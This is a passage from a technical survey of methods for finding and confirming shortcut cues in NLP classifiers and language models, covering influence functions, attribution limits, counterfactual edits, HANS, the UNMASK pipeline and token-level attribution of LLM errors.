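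In one of their inference examples, the model correctly answered that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most supportive training examples included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself, and the premise "Inverse price caps" paired with the hypothesis "Inward caps on price". Neither pair involves the passive, but in both the premise and hypothesis share many words. The correct answer may therefore rest on word overlap rather than the understanding of the passive that a developer might infer from it.

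Han and colleagues then measured this pattern for whole sets of predictions. For each test example, they plotted each training pair's word overlap against the pair's influence and fitted a curve with a squared term. A large positive coefficient on that term means overlap is high both among the pairs that most support the prediction and among those that most oppose it. The coefficient was about 0.0033 for the test sentences by McCoy and colleagues, whether the model answered "entailment" or not. For ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it was only 0.00065. When the researchers added a negation to the hypothesis, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and the one for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

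These results suggest that overlap affects the model even when it gives the other answer, which a count of its answers could not show. But influence functions may simply pick out training pairs that resemble the test pair. All the test pairs by McCoy and colleagues have complete overlap, so similar training pairs would have high overlap too. Han and colleagues call the pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used the cue. They also knew which cue to plot, while a developer who had no particular cue in mind would have to read the influential pairs and guess.

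Computing time also limits the search. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one prediction took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, so 500 predictions would take three and a half days. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes faster versions that leave out the curvature and take the dot product of the two gradients directly. Training examples with unusually large gradients can then dominate the results for many different predictions, so Han and Tsvetkov divide the dot product by the gradients' lengths, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

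They illustrate the score with a model that sorts texts into short and long. Each text began with an artificial token, A or B, which matched the text's length in about 90% of cases. For a typical long text beginning with B, other long texts beginning with B scored 0.15 higher on average than long texts beginning with A. If the model had used only length, the two groups should have had about the same influence. The test works for any cue, including length or overlap, as long as the developer can sort the training examples by it.

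### Highlighting words in the training examples

A developer given a list of influential reviews still has a lot to read. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of attribution. Their software finds the influential training examples, then highlights the words that made them influential. In one version, the word scores are the gradient of the influence with respect to the training example's words, $\nabla_{z} I(z, x)$. The software can also collect the top word from each influential example and list the most frequent of these words.

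They tried this on the film ratings. They trained a BERT model on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a rating. Reversing the rating, for example from 1 to 9, changed 34% of the predictions, and setting it to the extreme opposite of the review's label changed 38%. So this model used the ratings but also relied on the rest of the text, whereas Bastings and colleagues say that such classifiers "largely ignore" it. The next table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words.

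| Words come from | How the training examples were chosen | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test review | – | 64% | 78% |
| Training reviews | By influence | 98% | 78% |
| Training reviews | By similarity | 84% | 53% |

Random lists contained such a number 1.7% of the time. The best combination beat both ordinary heatmaps, but the worst did worse than either, and a developer looking for an unknown cue couldn't tell in advance which combination to use. Every test review also contained a rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest weakness of their approach is that it needs a good set of test examples, and finding reviews that expose an unknown cue is much of the difficulty.

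Explanation methods have revealed cues that researchers had not known about. A classifier for abusive tweets gave weight to "@", "!" and "you". Masking "you" changed 13.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, while masking a random word changed 1.8%. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the training examples with the most influence often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?". Changing "the same as" to "different from" should have reversed every answer, but the model changed only 23% of its answers. The cue was the form of the question, which a heatmap of one question would not have shown.

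### Do highlights help people find a fault in text?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could identify planted cues. They planted the cues in IMDB reviews by adding certain neutral adjectives to positive reviews, replacing names in positive reviews with six common first names, or leaving male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, each with a different cue and a different type of explanation. They saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, could type in new text to see how the model classified it, and had to name the cue.

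| Explanation | Cues found | Tries with new text | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Heatmap of the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were almost useless, and most people who saw them gave up early. Highlights helped, but even with the best version, people who knew the field missed more than half of the cues. The heatmaps may have been weaker than necessary. Bastings and colleagues say the team's integrated gradients also averaged the gradient's entries, and they blame this setting for the method's poor results on planted tokens.

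The task was also easier than a real search. The students knew that a cue existed and that it consisted of words linked to a label. They also saw only errors, and the researchers had made errors more likely by breaking the link between cue and label in the test set. In ordinary test data, the model would classify most reviews containing the cue correctly. Nobody did the task without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 31.6% came from the heatmap and how much from trying out new text. With nine participants, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could also be partly chance.

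### A search in employment tribunal cases

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) searches for shortcuts in real data with no planted cue. Its models predict whether a claim before the UK Employment Tribunal will succeed. Such a prediction is useful only before the decision, but researchers rarely get the documents filed at that stage, so the models take summaries of published judgments as input. Judges write these judgments after deciding the case, and a phrase such as "claimant failed to" can give away the outcome even though the instructions for the summaries excluded it.

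The data contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For testing, a legal expert read the full judgments and labelled 1,128 of the claims as "win", "loss" or "other". The researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each label's F1 combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds. The best simple model scored 62.3 out of 100. Law PhD students who specialise in employment law scored about 51 with the same summaries.

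The model's advantage over the specialists was suspicious. Annotators marked possible leaks in 289 of the test claims, about a quarter, and nearly all the trained models did better on these than on the rest. The exception was a model whose input was only single words. It could not use most of the phrases that leak an outcome, because "claimant" and "failed" mean little separately.

To find the phrases, Watson and colleagues used a model that gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases and adds up the weights. These weights explain the model's predictions exactly, so a developer doesn't need an attribution method. They asked DeepSeek, a large language model, to judge whether each phrase revealed the outcome, without showing it the weights. DeepSeek flagged 200 phrases, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend", which were more likely than the others to have very large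 weights. The UNMASK system by Ravuru and Srivastava also uses automation to propose cues.

The list is rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek's answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", may be part of the name of a claim about unpaid wages. If so, it would be known before the hearing and would be a fair basis for a prediction.

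Watson and colleagues then tested the list in three ways:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained on only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.6 |

A model given only the suspect phrases outscored the law students. The full model lost only 1.4 points without those phrases, and retraining recovered half of that loss. The phrases are enough to make many predictions, but most of those predictions have other support in the text, as in the review that contains both "3/10" and "dreadful".

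Watson and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the model can learn from legally relevant information. But the model may also have found leaks that DeepSeek missed, since the judges already knew the outcome when they chose which facts to include, even in the summaries. One way to separate the two explanations is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues, in which models performed worse when they used such documents. That drop is hard to interpret, because the earlier documents may also have lacked facts that properly influenced the judgment.

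## Confirming that the model uses the suspected cue

A search may identify several suspected cues, such as ratings, brand names or the phrase "respondents failed to". High attribution scores make these cues worth testing but do not prove that the model uses them, because very different models can produce the same scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification and cites work in which researchers altered an input so that the heatmap changed arbitrarily while the prediction stayed the same. An attribution is therefore a hypothesis, which the developer can test by running the model on other inputs, either existing examples where the cue suggests the wrong label or texts with the cue removed.

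### What the scores alone cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, have both properties.

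The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature moves by up to a distance $\delta$ from its current value. Pick any two possible responses, such as staying constant and rising. A user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide which response the model has. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right over all models with the first response, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance over all models with the second. Then, whatever the rule,

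$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing makes the two sides equal, so in the worst case no rule does better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. It also assumes a rich enough class of possible models, which holds for ordinary neural networks of moderate size.

An example with one feature shows why. The feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0, so completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. One model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Another model's output stays at 0 until the feature reaches 0.8, then climbs steeply, passing 1 when the feature equals 1. Both get a score of 1, but a small change to the feature has no effect on the first model's output and a large effect on the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any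 local response, some model has both.

The theorem does not cover the gradient, which always separates sensitive from insensitive models if the change is small enough. It also does not cover linear models or methods without completeness, such as leave-one-out, though these can fail for other reasons. Nor does it prove that integrated gradients will mislead a developer about a particular trained network. To test whether training avoids the bad cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used text.

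With text, the developer usually wants to know what happens when "7/10" is removed. The theorem doesn't address that question, because removing the cue moves the feature all the way to the baseline. Completeness doesn't answer it either. In the earlier example with two cues, integrated gradients gave each cue 0.5 whether removing one would leave the model's score at 1, halve it or reduce it to 0.

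Feature attributions are also less reliable when cues occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (they rise and fall together). *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring features in groups.

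Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a method that does work, which is to run the model many times on changed inputs. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random trials detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for 92%. With ten features that can change together, it takes about 20,000 trials to pass 90%. A suspected cue in a text is a much easier target, because the developer already knows what to change. The four tests below are in rough order of strength, starting with the weakest.

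### Examples where the cue and the label disagree

The easiest test uses existing labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, such as negative reviews that contain "8/10". The developer counts how often the model gives the answer the cue suggests, then does the same for negative reviews without a high rating and compares the two.

Such examples are rare when the cue works well as a shortcut. One of the standard MultiNLI evaluation sets has only 87 neutral pairs with a negation word. Ravuru and Srivastava found this to be the hardest group for BERT, whose worst-group accuracy averaged 62% over three training runs. With 87 examples, sampling error alone is about ±10 percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that the same shortage made choosing between image classifiers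 and tuning their settings unreliable.

These examples may also be unusual in several ways at once, a problem that more data would not solve. A negative review that contains "8/10" probably also contains more praise than most negative reviews, and the praise, rather than the rating, may cause the model's error.

### Deleting or masking the cue

Removing the cue from a review and running the model again avoids that problem, because the rest of the review stays the same. Researchers use two standard measures, both of which compare the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$ before and after the change:

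$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{changed}})$$

The comprehensiveness test removes the words that the explanation marks as important, and a large fall is a good sign. The sufficiency test keeps only those words, so the fall should be small.

Both measures share the main fault of the earlier removal tests, which is that the changed text is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then masks the word to measure its importance. The input is now only a mask token, which never occurred in that training. The model's output, and therefore the importance score, will depend largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

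The choice of replacement affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured the effect on BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or when they blocked attention to the removed words. On short film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Averaging over words that a language model suggested was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

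Hase and colleagues then added a copy of every training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. On SNLI, when a random search picked the best small set of words to keep, the ordinary models became 1.5 points more confident than before, while the models with the extra training became 15.4 points less confident. The ordinary models had been giving confident answers to fragments they had never been trained to classify. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also states explicitly that masking is a valid test only if the model saw masked contexts in training.

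But the extra training produces a different model, so it can't confirm that a model already in use relies on the cue. The same objection applies to remove-and-retrain, a test that *Double Trouble* (2021) describes. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring words from the data, trains a new classifier and measures the loss of accuracy. The result depends on what the new classifier can learn from the remaining words, which may differ from what the original classifier used.

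Another version replaces each deleted word with BERT's top prediction, which makes the text more natural but can restore the cue. If the developer masks the "7" in "7/10", BERT may well predict "8". *ICE* (2026) finds that the test results depend on how words are removed, and warns that replacement words may preserve part of the signal. A developer should therefore try at least two kinds of removal, and compare each with removing random words from the same reviews.

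Redundancy can also hide a real effect, as it did with "3/10" and "dreadful". The same thing happens inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that switching off one component may have no effect because others compensate. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests checking whether the model gives the same prediction from the remaining words alone. If it does, those words contain another sufficient reason, and the null result does not show that the model ignores the cue.

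It also helps to remove words in groups. Hase and colleagues wrote a search that starts from ten random sets of words and keeps any change that improves the result. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, removing the words it found lowered the ordinary models' confidence by 72.8 points, compared with 52.0 for the words LIME ranked highest. The developer should record the logit as well as the label. In a study of image classifiers, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) counts a cue as evidence if removing it lowers the score, even when the remaining evidence keeps the label the same.

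### Counterfactual edits

Because a counterfactual edit rewrites the text instead of deleting words, the result can still be a normal sentence. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the premise is about temples in Nepal that take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown. The edit removes the word "no", but the hypothesis still contradicts the premise.

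The example also shows how an edit can leave part of a cue in place. The rule for negation words lists "not" and "can't" but omits "cannot", so the program counted the cue as removed even though "cannot" remained. If the model responds to negative words in general, the test will understate the cue's effect.

An edit can also change too much. It may alter the correct label, so that the model should change its answer, or it may alter the text's length, tone or fluency. People can check for this, but large studies use language models as judges. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two such judges with human labels on 529 edited restaurant reviews. Keeping only the edits that both judges accepted removed 84% of the failed edits and raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. But it also removed half of the correct edits, partly for faults that the human labels did not cover.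 Strict filtering therefore leaves a smaller sample, which may consist mostly of texts that are easy to edit.

Simple programs can catch some errors that a judge might miss. The editing system in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has five automatic checks, including one that rejects a rewrite shorter than 0.75 times or longer than 1.30 times the original. The editing model may also mark an edit as infeasible, which is better than forcing it to produce a bad one.

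### Challenge sets

A challenge set consists of many examples written so that a suspected rule gives the wrong answer. The test set by McCoy and colleagues, called HANS, is the best-known one for inference. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
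| Is an unbroken string of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Is a complete grammatical part of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. For examples that depend on how a verb is used, they chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each relevant construction, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain the errors.

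The templates where the rule works are as important as those where it fails, because a model that couldn't understand the sentences should make mistakes on both kinds. Instead, the four models that did badly where the rules fail were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment". Crowd workers also found the sentences hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both kinds (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

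A challenge set is the strongest of the four tests because it combines many examples, controlled wording and a predicted direction of error. But it doesn't prove that a model follows one simple rule. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", whereas a model that always applied the overlap rule would have scored 0% on both types.

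An average score can also hide a shortcut that the model still uses. RoBERTa scores about 74% overall on HANS, but always answering "entailment" is correct for half of the test. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the other half, where the shortcut rules fail, by type of rule. RoBERTa got 80.5% right for the broadest rule, lexical overlap, but only 30.2% for subsequences (unbroken strings of words) and 40.7% for constituents (grammatical parts).

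HANS also has a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. If developers add similar sentences to the training data, a model could pass the test by learning the templates.

### UNMASK, from proposed cue to confirmed cue

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, automates the work from finding a cue to confirming it:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list.
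2. The system runs the code on the examples, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that it matches the description. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. The system also merges near-duplicates. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. A statistical test looks for links between each pattern and each label, with a correction for the number of tests. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5, and it must pass again on held-out data. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. After two further filters, the system ranks the patterns by odds ratio, coverage and precision and keeps the top ten.
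4. The system takes examples whose correct label contradicts the cue and compares how often the trained classifier predicts the cue's label with the cue present and with it absent.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue while keeping the label. The Python code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without seeing the intended answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
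6. The system compares the classifier's probability for the cue's label before and after each edit.

Written as a formula, with $y_k$ for the cue's label and $n$ for the number of edited pairs, the last step computes

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{original}})\Big]$$

A negative value means that removing the cue made the model less likely to give that label. UNMASK confirms a cue if the mean shift is below −0.03 (−3 percentage points) and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

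The following invented example applies the same steps to a film-review classifier. The suspected cue is a rating of 7/10 or higher, and the dataset has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews.

| Invented counts | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Negative reviews that the model calls positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a high rating | 320 | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Without a high rating | 4,680 | 4,920 | 246 (5%) |

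The odds of a positive label are 320/80 with a high rating and 4,680/4,920 without one, so the odds ratio in the data is 4.2. The last column shows that the model makes these errors six times as often when a high rating is present. The difference of 25 percentage points is 9.8 times its standard error, so chance is not a credible explanation, but extra praise in the 80 negative reviews with a high rating is still a credible one.

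The developer therefore edits 100 reviews to remove the rating and keep the praise. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls by 0.40 in 30 reviews and does not change in the other 70. The mean shift is −0.12, with a standard error of about 0.018, and UNMASK would confirm the cue. In the 70 unchanged reviews, the model may not have used the rating, or the praise may have been enough without it. To find out, the developer could replace the praise with neutral plot summary and check whether the model still predicts "positive" from the rating alone.

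### What UNMASK confirmed

The introduction to the UNMASK paper gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but the detailed results give that figure for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". The odds ratio does not by itself show that the model uses the cue.

All ten cues passed the comparison in step 4 on both BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits ruled any out. Nine cues were confirmed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the verdicts were the same in all three training runs. The mean shifts below are in percentage points.

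| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
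| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
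| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to the size of the shift. The three overlap cues have some of the lowest ratios but three of the four largest shifts.

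Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as proof that models don't always use a cue with a high odds ratio. The evidence for that is weak. The mean shift of −7.4 is close to the −7.9 for negation words, which they confirmed the models use, but this test had 27 pairs instead of 421. They estimate that it had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it doesn't show whether the models use this cue.

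Another reason the shifts for word overlap may be too large is that GPT-4o usually has to rewrite much of a sentence to leave two or fewer shared words, and the model may react to the rewriting. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't keep every other property of a text fixed. They also treat each shift as an upper limit on what the targeted cue contributes, because the edits removed co-occurring cues together.

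Using language models as editors and judges adds some error. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of a set of inference examples chosen because people disagree about them. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label. For inference, 45 out of 50 did.

Even an error rate of one in ten could distort the result. If those edits turn contradictions into neutral pairs, a model with no shortcut should lower its probability of "contradiction" on them, perhaps by 80 points, which would by itself produce a mean shift of −8 points. The real distortion is probably smaller, since all five failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely". A useful control would rewrite the same pairs just as heavily but keep the cue.

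The comparison between the two models is more convincing because both received the same edited pairs. On the three cues confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's mean shift was under 3 points. Wrong labels should have shifted RoBERTa's results too, so they are unlikely to explain BERT's results on these cues.

For toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten proposed cues on both models, although one, an interjection cue, failed on BERT when the edits had to leave the other cues in place. The largest shift, about −67 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are relevant to toxicity, so even after the test confirms that a model uses a cue, people still have to decide whether it should.

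UNMASK confirmed none of its suspected cues for sentiment. Its ten cues for each of two film-review datasets were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Five of the cues for the short reviews and eight of those for IMDB appeared in enough examples to be tested, and the mean shifts were only −0.26 and −0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect.

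BERT may still use these words. An edit that replaces "terrible" but keeps the review negative will usually leave or add other negative words, so a model that relies on such words would hardly change its answer. The experiment also used only one model and one training run, and none of the ten IMDB cues was a rating, the cue that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already shown to affect a BERT model.

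## Tracing the errors of large language models

The film and inference classifiers in earlier sections give one label per text. A large language model makes a separate prediction for each token of its answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token a model generates has its own attribution. Suppose the model miscalculates in the second line of its answer and copies the result into the last line. A heatmap for the last line will correctly highlight the copied number, but the developer still has to explain the miscalculation in the second line.

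Generated text also has no fixed set of labels. Many answers may be acceptable, so the developer has to decide what the model should have written instead. And prompts can be long, because an assistant that uses tools may read thousands of tokens of messages and tool output before it makes a mistake.

### Finding the first wrong token

Tan and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to apply attribution to such failures. They collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks.

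| Benchmark | Task | Parameters of the failing model | Failures | Usable pairs | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.6 billion | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 4 billion | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.6 billion | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6 billion | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

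A usable pair consists of the first wrong token and a replacement that leads the model back to a correct answer. The researchers look for the replacement among the model's ten most likely tokens at that point, then among those of a larger Qwen3 model. If neither list contains a suitable token, a person suggests one.

Even before anyone computes an attribution, the recovery test shows by intervention that one token decided the outcome. It is also the main reason so few failures qualify. Tan and colleagues found no valid replacement for about two thirds of the failures in instruction following and in tasks with tools, and for more than a third in mathematics and coding. In coding, they were even more often unable to identify the first wrong token (43.3% of failures). The results below therefore describe only mistakes that can be repaired by replacing a single token.

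The choice of replacement seems to have only a modest effect on which tokens score highest. When the researchers tried three other replacements for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

For each usable pair, AttnLRP divided the logit difference among the tokens of the prompt and the answer so far. A positive score means that a token supports the wrong token, and a negative score means that it supports the replacement.

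### Too little weight and too much

In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, and it clearly did in the model with 4 billion parameters but not in the one with 0.6 billion. Tan and colleagues call this pattern underweighting a relevant token.

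The opposite pattern, overweighting an irrelevant token, appears in a coding problem. The function takes two numbers, `a` and `b`, and one example in the prompt gives the larger number first. A correct loop must start from the smaller number, but the model started from `a`. An occurrence of "(a" in the prompt had a high score in this model and a much lower one in a larger model.

Underweighting was more common than overweighting on all four benchmarks. Of 20 instruction-following failures, 14 showed only underweighting, one showed only overweighting and five showed both. Overweighting was more common in coding and in tasks with tools.

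However, the term "underweighting" may cover two different faults. When Tan and colleagues compare attribution methods on the comma example, they report that AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". That fits their other account only if these words had large scores with the wrong sign, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. A developer would repair that fault differently from one in which the instruction has little effect. To tell the two apart, the developer could reword the prompt to ask for no punctuation except full stops. If the model then writes fewer commas, the word "commas" was probably part of the problem.

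Deciding which tokens are "relevant" also takes human judgement. Two annotators labelled the patterns independently and agreed on 39% of the instruction-following cases, 40% of the mathematics cases and 58% of the coding cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of 24 coding cases. Tan and colleagues do not report post-discussion agreement for the other benchmarks.

### Failures that stayed unexplained

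The detailed statistics cover 57 failures from the three benchmarks with short prompts. In 23 of them, the heatmap did not reveal the cause. For these, Tan and colleagues built a graph that follows the scores from layer to layer, with a node for the vector at each position in each layer.

In one such case, the prompt asks for product names in double angle brackets and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. After repeating the request, the model should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First", the word that follows the request in the prompt. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the bracket's, which gives odds of about 190 to 1. The graph shows that evidence for the bracket rises above evidence for "First" at layer 16 and falls below it again in later layers. But the heatmap already gave "First" a large positive score. A developer who noticed that the model had kept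 copying the prompt might not need the graph, unless they planned to alter particular layers.

Even with both tools, the annotators could not explain many failures. In the first round of labelling, they identified a pattern in 18 of 21 instruction-following cases, 12 of 19 coding cases and only 5 of 16 mathematics cases. These counts are approximate because the annotators later revised their definitions.

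The methods do worst on mathematics because the error often lies in a calculation inside the network. In one problem, the model had to work out $1.0175^{20}$, which is about 1.415. It correctly wrote "1.4" and then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". The model needs both "1.0175" and "20" to answer, so highlighting them explains little. The graph doesn't help much because it adds up all the numbers in a position's vector to get one score, which can show that information moved from one position to another but not how the model calculated the power. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons for such cases.

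In another mathematics case, most of the support for the wrong token came from the marker that opens the text, and very little came from the reasoning before that token. Similarly, the LSTM's default preference for "he" came from intercepts, not from words. Because such markers often collect very large scores, the researchers grey them out in their heatmaps, so a developer who looked only at the coloured words would have missed the cause.

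### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

To check the scores, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method, which failed in two of the 60 cases. They suggest that developers use the heatmap to find the few words in a prompt that most need rewriting.

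This is good evidence that the methods find influential tokens, but "fix rate", the paper's term for the share of successes, overstates the result. Masking counted as a success if the model stopped preferring the wrong token, even if it then preferred another wrong one. Tan and colleagues also don't report how many randomly chosen tokens would have to be masked to get the same effect. Masking worked on every mathematics case in the sample, although most mathematics failures had no explanation, so a developer can change a wrong answer without understanding why the model gave it.

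### Do larger models improve for the right reasons?

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the instruction-following examples that the smallest model had failed. The larger models corrected most of the failures. As model size increased, the scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became more negative, meaning that each part supported the correct token more strongly. The researchers conclude that larger models make "genuine improvements" and that this strengthens confidence in scaling.

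Much of that shift follows from arithmetic, because the scores add up to the logit difference, apart from the shares that AttnLRP leaves unassigned. If a larger model prefers the correct token, the difference is negative, and so is the sum of most of the scores. For the same reason, the finding that scores were negative in corrected cases and barely changed in uncorrected ones mostly restates which cases the larger models got right.

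How much each part of the prompt contributed to the change is more informative. The instruction's average score was zero or slightly positive in the smallest model and clearly negative in the other two, as expected if the larger models take more account of it. But a model that reacts to the word "commas" without understanding "not allowed" could produce the same scores. A better test would be to change the instruction to "use plenty of commas" and see whether the larger models use more commas.

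The choice of cases also favours the larger models. Every case is a prompt on which the smallest model failed, so almost any other model would do better on some of them, even one of the same size trained from a different random initialisation. Testing such a model would show how much of the improvement comes from size, as would testing the smallest model on prompts that a larger model failed.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues studied Olmo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published intermediate versions. They took instruction-following failures from an early stage of its fine-tuning on example answers and tracked them through 12 later versions. The preference for the wrong tokens fell steadily. The two largest drops came mainly from the scores of the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's score changed more gradually. Early training may therefore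 have weakened the influence of the surrounding text more than it strengthened attention to the instruction. Both experiments are compatible with improvement for the right reasons, but neither rules out a better shortcut.

### Graphs of internal features

Contrastive attribution has to start from a wrong token, so it is less useful when the model reaches a correct final answer by a bad method. Ren and colleagues found many such answers in science benchmarks. A developer needs to see the intermediate steps inside the network to study these answers.

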